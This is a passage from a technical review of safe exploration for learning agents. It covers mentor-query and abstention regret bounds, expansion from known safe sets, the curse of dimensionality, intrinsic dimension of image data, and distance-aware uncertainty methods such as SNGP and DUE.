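Inside the region, then, the agent acts until it has evidence of harm, which it gets quickly if the harm is severe but may never get if the harm is mild. In an example with one dimension, 500,000 steps, a reward of 1 minus the distance from the origin, and noise with a variance of 1, the region extends 13.1 units in each direction and each cube is an interval of length 0.0126. With the usual constant in the noise margin, the agent gives up on an interval at distance 6, where acting loses 5, after about 5 attempts. At distance 2, where acting loses 1, it needs about 110 attempts. At distance 1.1, where acting loses only 0.1, it would need about 14,000. If the states come from a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, this last interval receives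 only about 900 visits, so the agent never gives up on it and loses 0.1 on each visit.

Up to constants, expected regret is at most

(L + v) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × p,

where v is the variance of the noise and p is the probability that a state falls outside the region. The first term covers exploration inside the region. The second covers opportunities that the agent misses outside it, at a cost of at most 1 each. For any fixed distribution, p goes to zero as the region grows, so the regret is sublinear. This can take a long time. With Cauchy states, p is about 4.8 percent at 500,000 steps and still 2.3 percent at 10^12.

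For shorter runs, the bound guarantees nothing. In one dimension with 500,000 steps, the first term exceeds the number of steps even without the factor L + v. In Liaw and Plaut's simulations of this length, the agent did much better than the bound suggests. They compared the agent with always acting, always abstaining, and a standard algorithm for Lipschitz rewards that explores freely. The simulations used Gaussian and Cauchy states and two reward functions: one where acting always earns 1, and one where it earns 1 minus the distance.

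When acting was always good, both learning algorithms did well. When the reward fell with distance, always acting did terribly, and always abstaining lost a steady amount per step. The standard algorithm still succeeded with Gaussian states, because very distant states almost never occurred. It failed badly with Cauchy states, while the cautious agent did well in all four settings. The simulations used one-dimensional data designed to satisfy the assumptions. Liaw and Plaut offer them as illustrations, not as a rigorous test.

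### The limits of caution

The second impossibility theorem shows that a cautious agent also needs some states that are not too unfamiliar. Suppose every state lies at distance T from the origin. Acting might earn 1 everywhere, or 1 minus L times the distance. Both possibilities fit what the agent knows at the start, and it can find out which is true only by acting.

Suppose T is 10,000, L is 1, and both possibilities are equally likely. If the agent ever acts, it loses 9,999 in the bad case, or about 5,000 on average. If it never acts, it misses 10,000 in the good case, or 5,000 on average. Either way, its regret is proportional to T. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with the added option to decline both.

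The theorem places the states farther away as T grows. If they stayed at distance 10, the trusted region would reach them once T exceeded about 22,000, and the agent would start acting there. The states would be no safer, because a longer run only makes a given loss smaller in proportion to the total. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T.

An algorithm with sublinear regret can still cause a particular harm, such as a death. Inside the trusted region, a single action can lose nearly L × ln T, and the agent may take that action to learn from it. The region's radius doesn't depend on L, so a steeper reward function makes the same exploration more dangerous. The algorithm also requires L, the noise level and T as inputs, whereas the agent with a mentor doesn't need L.

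The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is plausible for software that can decline a request, but not for a car in the middle of a motorway. Liaw and Plaut point out that earlier work with a safe fallback action usually also assumes that no single violation of a safety limit can exceed a certain size, and that the fallback action meets the limit with a known margin. These assumptions let an agent explore aggressively with some known probability. Liaw and Plaut need neither, because Lipschitz continuity limits how bad a state near the origin can be.

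### Expanding outward from a known safe set

A stricter approach is to act only where the evidence shows it is safe. Suppose an agent controls a reactor whose pressure must not exceed 100 bar, and the pressure rises by at most 5 bar for each unit on a dial. At setting 4 the gauge reads 90 bar, so every setting up to 6 is safe. At 6 it reads 95, so 7 is safe too. The steps get shorter as the pressure approaches the limit, and the agent never crosses it.

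SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known method of this kind. It replaces the fixed slope with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate for every untested setting and a margin of error that narrows near tested ones. A setting counts as safe if even the pessimistic end of its margin meets the limit. The designer still has to make a similarity assumption by choosing a kernel, a function that determines how much a measurement at one setting reveals about another.

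*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to machines such as drones and racing cars that can't return to a starting point after each trial. The agent knows which regions it must avoid, but not exactly how the machine will respond to its controls. It keeps every model that is consistent with its measurements, and carries out a plan only if, under all of these models, the plan avoids the forbidden regions and can end in a known safe set. Among such plans, it looks for one that would reach an informative state under at least one model. The agent then learns either from the measurement it takes there or from how the machine deviates from that model.

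The agent stays safe throughout with a probability the designer can choose, and it finishes exploring after a finite time. The proof assumes an initial safe set in which the agent can remain indefinitely and move around, bounded noise, and a known limit on how irregular the machine's behavior can be. This last assumption serves the same purpose as a known L.

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) present a method that needs only one initially safe control setting and one from which the system can be reset. They state that safe learning can't begin without such a starting point. The method tries each chosen setting many times, estimates how likely the system is to stay in the safe region, then moves to the most uncertain setting that still meets the required probability.

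In their experiment with a simulated vehicle, this caution made predictions of safety much less accurate. After 1,000 rounds, the mean squared error between predicted and actual safety across a wide range of settings was 0.002 without any safety requirement, and 0.70 when every trial had to be safe with a probability of at least 90 percent. A constant guess of one half would have an error of at most 0.25. The method's estimate of safety falls toward zero far from its data, so it treats unexplored settings as dangerous even if they are safe. It is right to err toward caution, but the method learns little about settings the vehicle could have used. The requirement is also loose, since a 10 percent risk in each of 1,000 trials would make an accident almost certain.

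An agent that expands outward can't reach a safe region on the other side of a dangerous one. Prajapat and colleagues limit their guarantee to policies that connect to the initial ones through safe policies, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues observe that exploration can stop at the edge of the connected safe region. If the reactor were dangerous between settings 8 and 9 but safe again above 9, the agent would never learn that the higher settings were safe. An agent with a mentor could ask for help at setting 10. The agent of Liaw and Plaut would also discover the safe settings if they lay within its trusted region, but it would try the dangerous ones along the way.

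All these methods also require that the agent can measure danger before any harm occurs, for example with a pressure gauge. The models with a mentor were designed for cases where the agent can't.

### Which combinations are enough

The table lists these results alongside the positive theorems. In the row on earning reward, Plaut and colleagues apply local generalization to the transitions between states. "Yes" applies to sufficiently long runs, in which the agent makes queries on a shrinking share of steps.

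| Help available | Smoothness | Limit on the mentor's policy | States | Is a guarantee possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Local generalization | None | Independent, uniform | No |
| Mentor | None | Finite VC dimension | Independent, uniform | Not in general, but yes for thresholds |
| Mentor | Local generalization | Finite VC dimension | σ-smooth | Yes, subconstant regret |
| Mentor | Local generalization | Finite Littlestone dimension | Any | Yes, subconstant regret |
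| Mentor | Local generalization | Few changes of action along a line | Any | Yes, subconstant regret |
| Mentor | Local generalization | Finite VC dimension | Any | Unknown in general |
| Mentor, agent must also earn reward | Local generalization for transitions | Finite VC or Littlestone dimension | Depend on the agent's actions; σ-smooth if only the VC dimension is finite | Yes, sublinear regret |
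| Safe option to abstain, one state where acting is good | Lipschitz rewards | No mentor | Independent, from a fixed distribution | Yes, sublinear regret |
| Safe option to abstain, one state where acting is good | Lipschitz rewards | No mentor | All at distance T | No |
| Known safe set, measurable danger | Kernel or Lipschitz bound | No mentor | Within reach of the safe set | Yes, safe with high probability, but only in the connected safe region |

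## Counting the requests for help as dimensions grow

Most of the examples so far described a state with a single number, such as a diameter or a braking distance. Encoding a street scene takes many more numbers. As the number of dimensions n rises, the number of answers an agent needs to have one near every state grows exponentially. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality, and it largely determines whether the guarantee for an agent with a mentor is useful in practice.

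### Covering a space with answers

Each state where the agent has an answer from the mentor is the center of a ball whose radius is the familiarity threshold, ε. If the balls together cover the state space, every new state is within ε of an example. The covering number is the smallest number of balls that can cover the space. For a region of diameter D in n dimensions, it is roughly (D/ε)^n, so halving ε multiplies it by about 2^n. With ε at one tenth of D, the covering number is roughly 10 in one dimension, 1,000 in three and 10 billion in ten.

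The agent may need a query for each ball. The packing argument of Plaut and colleagues gives a similar figure by comparing volumes. Balls of radius ε/2 around states more than ε apart can't overlap, and they must all fit into a region only slightly larger than the original one. The theorem leaves out large factors that depend only on n. The proof's bound on queries per action is about 1,100 times (D/ε)^n in ten dimensions and about 10^32 times (D/ε)^n in a hundred.

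The agent also takes k random lessons from the mentor, which leave it with about T/k wrong proposals. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the designer has to keep two quantities small:

- total regret: ε × T/k
- queries: k + T/k + (1/ε)^n

Regret vanishes only if k grows faster than εT. The upper bound on queries is lowest when k and (1/ε)^n are about equal, which happens at ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where both equal T^(n/(n+1)). Regret stays constant at that point, so k must grow somewhat faster. Plaut and colleagues keep this ε and raise the exponent of k to (2n+1)/(2n+2), halfway between n/(n+1) and 1. The share of steps on which the agent queries then falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), reaching 10 percent when T = 10^(2n+2).

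| Dimensions | Exponent of the query bound | Steps until queries fall to 10% | Steps until 1% | Longer run needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 10^4 | 10^8 | 16 times |
| 2 | 0.833 | 10^6 | 10^12 | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.955 | 10^22 | 10^44 | 4 million times |
| 100 | 0.995 | 10^202 | 10^404 | 6 × 10^60 times |

A machine that had made a billion decisions per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26 by now. In ten dimensions, that is enough steps for the bound on queries to fall to 10 percent of steps, but far too few for it to fall to 1 percent. In a run of a million steps, the bound allows queries on 53 percent of steps in ten dimensions and on 93 percent in a hundred. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n. Other settings of k and ε would not help much. Any choice that makes this bound on regret vanish keeps the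 bound on queries above T^(n/(n+1)), so reaching 10 percent always takes more than 10^(n+1) steps.

### The same exponent when every error is recoverable

Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found the same exponent for an agent that can recover from any mistake, so the exponent doesn't come only from the need to be careful everywhere. Their agent has no mentor and learns from the rewards it sees. They assume that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz continuous and that the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state, so an early error can't lower the average the agent can still achieve.

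The algorithm cuts each side of an n-dimensional cube into m pieces and treats all states in a cell alike. Learning about the m^n cells adds about m^n × √T to the regret, and ignoring the differences within cells adds about T/m. The two amounts are equal when m = T^(1/(2n+2)), which gives a regret of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In one dimension with 10^8 steps, the agent uses 100 cells, and each amount is about a million.

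The exact match may be partly a coincidence, since Ortner and Ryabko balance cell size against noise in the rewards, while Plaut and colleagues balance wrong proposals against queries. But both results depend on n because the agents have to learn about each small region separately. This dependence remains even when an agent is allowed to crash any number of times, so it comes from relying on similarity rather than from the demand for safety.

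Ortner and Ryabko prove only that regret must grow at least as fast as √T, a limit that doesn't depend on n, so their results leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the higher regret in more dimensions. Theorists know more about a simpler problem, the Lipschitz bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks a point from a space, such as the dose of a drug, and receives a noisy reward whose average changes gradually from point to point. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) gives an algorithm with a regret of about T^((n+1)/(n+2)). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this "essentially the best possible" and states a matching lower bound. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) proves a lower bound for every algorithm in terms of a related measure of dimension.

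A smooth reward function can have a small improvement almost anywhere. Suppose all points in an n-dimensional space earn the same average reward, except those in one ball of radius ε, where the reward is up to ε higher. The ball could be in about (1/ε)^n places, and the agent needs about 1/ε² trials in each to tell the improvement from noise. Until it has taken about (1/ε)^(n+2) steps, it will probably keep losing ε per step. Reducing the loss to 0.1 per step therefore takes about 1,000 steps in one dimension, 10^12 in ten and 10^102 in a hundred.

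These lower bounds apply to learners that rely on smoothness alone. They don't prove that an agent with a mentor has to ask equally often, because the mentor's answers contain no noise and the policy class supplies further information. *Learning When Not to Learn* covers agents without a mentor, and its regret bound is worse than the bandit bound because it has the same exponent but an extra factor of (ln T)^(n+1). In ten dimensions, with other constants set to 1, this factor moves the 10 percent mark from 10^12 steps to about 10^404. Liaw and Plaut describe their bound as most meaningful in low-dimensional settings.

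### When near and far hardly differ

High dimensions also make near and far points harder to tell apart, and the distance check depends on that difference. For two points drawn uniformly at random from an n-dimensional unit cube, the squared distance is a sum of n squared coordinate differences that average 1/6 each, so the typical distance grows as √(n/6). The standard deviation of the distance stays near 0.24 whatever the dimension. In one dimension, the points are 0.33 apart on average, so a spread of 0.24 means that some pairs are very close and others are far apart. In 1,000 dimensions, the average distance is 12.9, and nearly all pairs are within a few percent of it.

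If the agent has stored a million random examples in the 1,000-dimensional cube, the nearest one to a new state is still about 11.8 away. With a threshold of 11 the agent would ask almost every time, and with a threshold of 13 almost never. Local generalization doesn't help it choose a threshold. If L is small enough that copying the nearest example's answer lowers the payoff by at most 0.001, then copying a typical example's answer lowers it by at most about 0.0011, so it hardly matters which example the agent copies. If L is larger, copying even the nearest example's answer may be unsafe.

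A distance check can also miss a change in a single important measurement. In the icy road example, the check would make the car ask for help if the encoding included temperature. But if temperature is one of 1,000 coordinates, a difference across its full range from 0 to 1 raises a typical distance only from 12.91 to 12.94, an increase far smaller than the ordinary spread of 0.24. The designer therefore has to know beforehand that temperature matters and give it much more weight than the other coordinates.

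However, independent coordinates are the worst case. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors, and random pixels almost never form a recognizable scene.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Photographs of one sculpture may have thousands of pixels, but if only the camera's position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, the images lie on a three-dimensional surface within the space of all images. Their intrinsic dimension is then three, and the agent needs answers only along this surface. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* makes a similar point for bandits. Its analysis depends only on the number of balls needed to cover the space, so it works for any space with a suitable distance. The counting argument of Plaut and colleagues also works with the intrinsic dimension d in place of n.

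The designer then has to estimate the dimension d to set k and ε. If the estimate is too low, the limit on queries may not hold, but the agent is no less safe, because the regret bound depends on ε and the number of wrong proposals, not directly on d.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated d from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbors. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors inside it, while in d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2^d. They checked the method on artificial images with at most 10 free inputs, and the estimates were near 10. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, they estimated a dimension between 26 and 43.

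Newer methods that use diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images, give much higher figures. In *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) add slight noise to an image and have the model identify the noise. The model can detect noise that pushes the image off the surface, but not noise that moves it along the surface to another plausible image. The remaining error, summed over all directions, estimates the dimension.

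On an artificial surface of 128 dimensions, the kind of nearest-neighbor method that Pope and colleagues used was off by 79 to 85, while the diffusion method was off by less than 5. On a curved surface of 32 dimensions, the nearest-neighbor method often did better, with errors of about 3, compared with 4 to 29 for diffusion. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) estimates that the MNIST handwritten digits have about 130 dimensions, where Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13, and argues that methods without a generative model underestimate the dimension of images. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators on 698 images of a sculpted face and on the digit 1 from MNIST. Most of the estimates for the face are fairly close to the presumed three dimensions, but one is 26.

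The last column of the table puts these estimates into the formula 10^(2d+2).

| Images | Estimated dimension | Steps until queries fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sculpted face, eight estimators | 3.5 to 26 | 10^9 to 10^53 |
| Digit 1, eight estimators | 8 to 85 | 10^18 to 10^171 |
| All ten digits, nearest neighbors | 7 to 13 | 10^16 to 10^28 |
| All ten digits, diffusion model | about 130 | 10^262 |
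| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), nearest neighbors | 13 to 26 | 10^28 to 10^54 |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbors | 26 to 43 | 10^54 to 10^88 |

Even with the lowest estimate of intrinsic dimension for ordinary photographs, the machine that started at the Big Bang would not have reached the 10 percent mark after 4 × 10^26 decisions. Using intrinsic dimension instead of the number of pixels helps enormously, but it makes the guarantee useful only for very simple scenes.

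The estimates also depend on the scale at which the data are examined. Yeats and colleagues applied their method to cat pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. At low noise, the pictures filled most of the 16,384 dimensions of the generator's compressed format. At high noise, they looked like a single point. Real data lie in a layer of some thickness around a surface. A thickness of 0.01 in each of 990 irrelevant directions is enough to put two pictures of the same scene about 0.44 apart. An agent with a smaller threshold will treat every picture as unfamiliar. If the surface has ten dimensions, the theorem's threshold is below 0.44 for any run longer than about 7,400 steps. The designer has to remove such noise from the encoding first, for example by using learned image features.

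A single intrinsic dimension may not describe a whole collection of data. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) finds that dimension varies widely between classes of images in most collections. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also finds large differences and concludes that the intrinsic dimension of real data may have no overall limit. A designer would therefore have to plan for the most complicated region the agent may enter.

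An agent that takes instructions needs to know the dimension of the set of all texts it might receive, but the usual measurements for language are of something else. *Short-PHD* (2025) treats a single text as a cloud of points, one for each word or word fragment, and uses the cloud's dimension to detect machine-written text. The cloud for one text doesn't reveal the dimension of the whole set, so these figures don't belong in the formula. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) cites a finding that may matter here: common words have simple, low-dimensional neighborhoods, while rare or specialized terms need more dimensions. If the same is true of whole situations, the agent needs the most answers for rare or specialized situations, where it has the fewest.

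### Collecting the answers beforehand

Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent an initial set of offline data so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own queries. They expect this could improve their bounds significantly. Someone still has to supply about 10 billion answers for a ten-dimensional space at a threshold of one tenth of the diameter. But thousands of drivers, for example, can record their actions in parallel before the agent acts, so no one has to wait for a reply.

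Such data would save few queries under the theorem's own settings, because most queries are random lessons. The data helps by allowing a smaller ε, which reduces the regret from each wrong proposal and so lets the agent manage with fewer lessons. Halving the lessons at the same level of regret means halving ε, which takes about 2^n times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. If the recorded states resemble those the agent will meet, the data could also replace some of the lessons.

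In exchange, the designer assumes that the data cover the states that matter. Careful people seldom come close to disaster, so their records contain few examples of how to act when it is near. A driver who never skids, for example, leaves no record of how to handle a skid. Such gaps lead to more queries but don't make the agent less safe, as long as it keeps its threshold and asks wherever it has no example nearby. The danger is greater if the recorded people would act differently from the mentor, because local generalization depends on all the answers coming from one policy.

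### Structure beyond smoothness

Image classifiers do better than the covering argument suggests. Covering a 43-dimensional surface with balls half its diameter would take about 2^43, or 9 trillion, examples. Pope and colleagues point out that networks often learn from a few hundred or a few thousand images per class, and they take this as evidence that image data has very low intrinsic dimension. In their experiments, classifiers did need more examples as the intrinsic dimension rose, while the number of pixels made little difference. But even at the dimensions they estimate, covering would take far more examples than the networks use, so the networks must be exploiting something besides smoothness. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of performance in rare and dangerous states.

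*Policy Zooming* (2024) belongs to a line of work that keeps the smoothness assumption but divides the space unevenly, using small cells only where the agent's choices look promising. The relevant dimension then depends partly on how much of the space is nearly optimal. The approach assumes that the promising part is small and that the agent can find it from rewards, which an agent with a mentor never sees. For tasks without resets, one method that the paper cites still has an effective dimension of at least three more than twice the number of state dimensions. With ten state dimensions that is at least 23, compared with 22 in the corresponding exponent of Ortner and Ryabko.

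An agent with a mentor could instead ask for help mainly where the mentor's action changes, as the interval-splitting agent does on a line. But in n dimensions, the boundary between "brake" and "drive on" is usually a surface with n − 1 dimensions. Covering only this surface lowers the 10 percent mark in ten dimensions from 10^22 steps to 10^20, and the agent still has to find the surface.

Assuming linear structure reduces the number of requests far more. A linear function of 1,000 features has 1,000 unknown weights, so 1,000 suitably varied answers without noise determine it everywhere, as in the route-planning example. *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024) cites a regret of about √T for continuous environments where the long-run value of a state is a linear function of known features. The number of features affects the constants but no longer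 the exponent of T. However, the designer loses the protection against surprises that smoothness offers, because the agent will apply the linear formula to states where it may not hold.

Compositional structure breaks one large decision into several small ones. If the mentor judges 50 pairs of measurements separately and stops when any pair is dangerous, the agent can learn each pair separately too. This requires the mentor to say which pair was the problem. At a resolution of one hundredth, the agent then needs 50 × 100², or 500,000, cells instead of the 10^200 for all 100 measurements together. A hierarchy can also reduce the number of cells. If the mentor first sorts situations into 20 kinds, and only three measurements matter within each kind, then 20 × 100³, or 20 million, cells are enough once the agent can tell the kinds apart.

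Both calculations assume that the designer knows how to divide the decision into parts and that the parts don't interact. A car may be safe on ice at low speed and on a dry road at high speed, but crash on ice at high speed. An agent that learned about road surface and speed separately would find both familiar and have no reason to ask for help.

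## Choosing a distance for images and other perception

An agent that sees through a camera has to reduce each picture to one number, its distance from the nearest example in which the mentor took the proposed action. It can compare the pixels directly or compare features that a neural network extracts from them. Pixel distance is almost useless, and learned features can leave out what makes a situation dangerous.

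### Distance between pixels

Suppose a car's camera takes color pictures of 200 by 200 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, so a picture is a list of 120,000 numbers. The car is at a junction beside a fence that fills a quarter of the picture, with white bars and black gaps that are each two pixels wide. The table gives the straight-line distance between the original picture and the picture after each of three changes to the scene, counting only the pixels mentioned.

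| Change | Effect on the numbers | Pixel distance | Does the right action change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera turns slightly, and the fence moves two pixels sideways | 30,000 values change by 1 | 173 | No |
| The sun comes out, and the whole picture gets brighter | 120,000 values rise by 0.05 | 17 | No |
| A traffic light of 3 by 3 pixels turns from green to red | 18 values change by 1 | 4.2 | Yes |

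No single familiarity threshold lets the agent both notice the red light, which requires a threshold below 4.2, and accept the moved fence as familiar, which requires one above 173.

Local generalization can still hold here. If driving through the red light were certain to cause a crash, this pair of pictures would require L to be at least 1/4.2, or 0.24. But to keep the loss from a reused answer under 0.001, the threshold would have to be about 0.0042. Cameras commonly record 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest change to a single value is 1/255, or 0.0039. The agent would therefore recognize a picture only if it differed from a stored one by at most one step in one value, so in practice it would ask about every picture.

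Sound has the same problem. Delaying a steady 500 Hz tone by one millisecond turns every peak of the wave into a trough. If the distance is computed from the recorded values, the delayed tone is twice as far from the original as silence is, although a listener can't tell the two tones apart.

### Distance between learned features

In a neural network that classifies pictures, the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses them to choose a class. Training favors features that make the classes easy to separate, so two pictures of the same object often get similar features even if their pixels differ greatly. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call distance between inputs "less meaningful" for images and compute distances from 640 features instead.

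The simplest feature-based detector finds the nearest stored example. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a version that uses DINOv2, a large vision model trained on pictures from across the internet, to compute features for each small patch of a picture. The detector stores the patches of a few normal pictures. For each patch of a new picture, it finds the stored patch with the smallest cosine distance, 1 − u·v, where u and v are the two patches' feature vectors scaled to length 1. This distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

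Using patches helps with the traffic light because the lamp gets its own score instead of being averaged with the rest of the street. An agent that follows the rule of Plaut and his coauthors would keep a separate store of patches for each of the mentor's actions. If the driver never drove on at a red light, the store for "go" would contain no red lamp facing the car, and the patch would look unfamiliar. But that store might contain red lamps that faced a side street, so the agent would also have to consider the lamp's position in the picture.

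Another common detector compares a picture with the average of each class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the formula for this Mahalanobis distance as

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where e(x) is the list of features of picture x and μ_c is the average list for class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much the features normally vary, alone and together. A picture that deviates from the average by 5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 scores only 0.25. The same deviation in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 100.

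For an agent with a mentor, the average is a risky substitute for real examples. Suppose a driver has kept going when obstacles were 3 meters to the left or right of the car's path. If the only feature is the obstacle's sideways position, the average is 0, so an obstacle straight ahead counts as the most typical case for continuing. The regret bound requires a real example within the threshold, and the nearest real example here is 3 meters away.

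Irrelevant features can obscure useful ones in the Mahalanobis distance too. Li, Lu and colleagues measured how much this matters for four networks trained on ImageNet. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Keeping only the most useful directions among the features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers had to look at the unfamiliar pictures to choose these directions, and directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others. An agent therefore can't choose the right directions before it knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

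### Feature collapse

Training doesn't make a network keep information that its task doesn't require. Plaut's coffee robot, trained on uncluttered surfaces, may have a network that represents the mugs and the ingredients but nothing else. A surface with a vase on it can then produce the same features as an empty one, which researchers call feature collapse.

Feature collapse is worse for the agent than a large L. The two surfaces are at distance zero, so local generalization holds only if copying an answer from the empty surface loses nothing. If a movement that was safe on the empty surface knocks over the vase, no value of L is large enough to satisfy that assumption, and no threshold makes the robot ask.

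Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect with two clusters of points in a plane. They trained a network to tell the clusters apart and then computed features for a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty area landed on one of the clusters. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

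One popular training method even rewards collapse. It uses a Gaussian process as the last layer, which becomes less certain farther from its data. Training includes a penalty equal to the logarithm of a determinant, and van Amersfoort and colleagues show that this penalty is smallest when the features lie close together or along a line. For two pictures at feature distance d, ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 0.98 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, so training can reduce the penalty by moving the two pictures' features closer together.

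A designer might add an extra class for "anything else" to try to make the network keep more information. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network learned to put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. The robot would need training pictures of objects that resemble the vase.

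### Networks that preserve distance

Another remedy is to build a network that can't merge distant inputs. Let h(x) be the features of input x. The designer requires two positive numbers, a and b, such that for every pair of inputs

a × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b × ‖x − x′‖.

The upper limit is ordinary Lipschitz continuity, which keeps a tiny change in the picture from causing a large change in the features. The lower limit prevents collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have features that are some distance apart too.

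Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, enforce both limits in a method called SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. It relies on residual blocks, a common component that adds a correction g(x) to its input and so outputs x + g(x). The argument is short:

1. Suppose g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, where α is less than 1.
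2. The block then lengthens or shortens the difference between two inputs by at most a fraction α, so the new distance is between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the old one.
3. After m blocks, the distance is between (1 − α)^m and (1 + α)^m times the original.

SNGP uses spectral normalization to keep α small. After every training step, it estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if this factor exceeds a chosen limit.

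The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With 11 blocks and α = 0.1, the features preserve every distance to within a factor of about 3. With α = 0.5, a distance may shrink to 0.0005 of its original value or grow 86-fold. The theorem also allows α = 1, but the lower limit is then zero, so different inputs may have identical features.

In practice, even the upper limit may not hold. Many networks rescale their features in steps called batch normalization, which SNGP leaves unconstrained. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these steps can stretch distances in trained networks by a factor of up to about 12. Their own method, DUE, constrains these steps too.

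The last layer of SNGP is a Gaussian process, which converts feature distance into uncertainty. With a single noise-free example at distance d, the uncertainty is 1 − exp(−d²), on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

An earlier method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), measures the distance from a picture's features to the center of each class. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that DUQ adds a gradient penalty to avoid feature collapse. The penalty grows as the network's sensitivity at a training input moves above or below a fixed value. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, and van Amersfoort and his coauthors report that training is sensitive to the penalty's weight.

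Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether they could detect pictures from two other collections. One contains street photographs of house numbers. The other, CIFAR-100, is harder to detect because its photographs show different objects in the same style as CIFAR-10. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The two columns aren't directly comparable because the score for random guessing depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

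| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 |

SNGP did best on both tests and classified familiar pictures almost as accurately as the ordinary network (95.9 against 96.0 percent). On the harder test, the Gaussian process, which measures distance, accounted for 0.052 of the total improvement of 0.070 on its own. Adding spectral normalization, which preserves distance, contributed only the remaining 0.018.

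Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a much larger effect. One method that used a Gaussian process had an AUROC of 0.498 on the house numbers without the two limits and 0.959 with them. For another, the AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the versions with and without the limits also used different network designs, which may account for some of the difference.

SNGP can also become overconfident about unfamiliar inputs as its training data grows, which matters for an agent that keeps learning. To save computation, it approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random functions. Van Amersfoort and his coauthors trained it on 1,000 points and then on a million, with a gap in the middle of the data both times. The model was uncertain in the gap after 1,000 points, but after a million it was as confident there as in areas with plenty of data. After seeing many situations, an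 agent with this model could stop asking about ones it had never seen. DUE replaces the random functions with a small set of representative points and stays uncertain in the gap.

### Preserving the wrong distance

Even a network that preserved pixel distances would not help at the junction, because the moved fence would still be 173 away and the red light only 4.2. To put the red light farther away than the moved fence, the network has to stretch the red-light difference at least 41 times as much as the fence difference. With 11 blocks and α = 0.1, it can stretch one difference at most 9 times as much as another. With α = 0.5, that ratio can exceed 177,000, but the guarantee then also allows differences to shrink 2,000-fold, which is close to the collapse it was meant to prevent.

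*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) states the general objection that the two limits refer to a fixed distance between inputs, and a good one can be difficult to choose for high-dimensional data. A useful encoding should ignore a slight turn of the camera, so it has to shrink that difference to almost nothing. An encoding that ignores the vase shrinks a difference that matters in the same way, and a lower limit that applies to every pair of pictures doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

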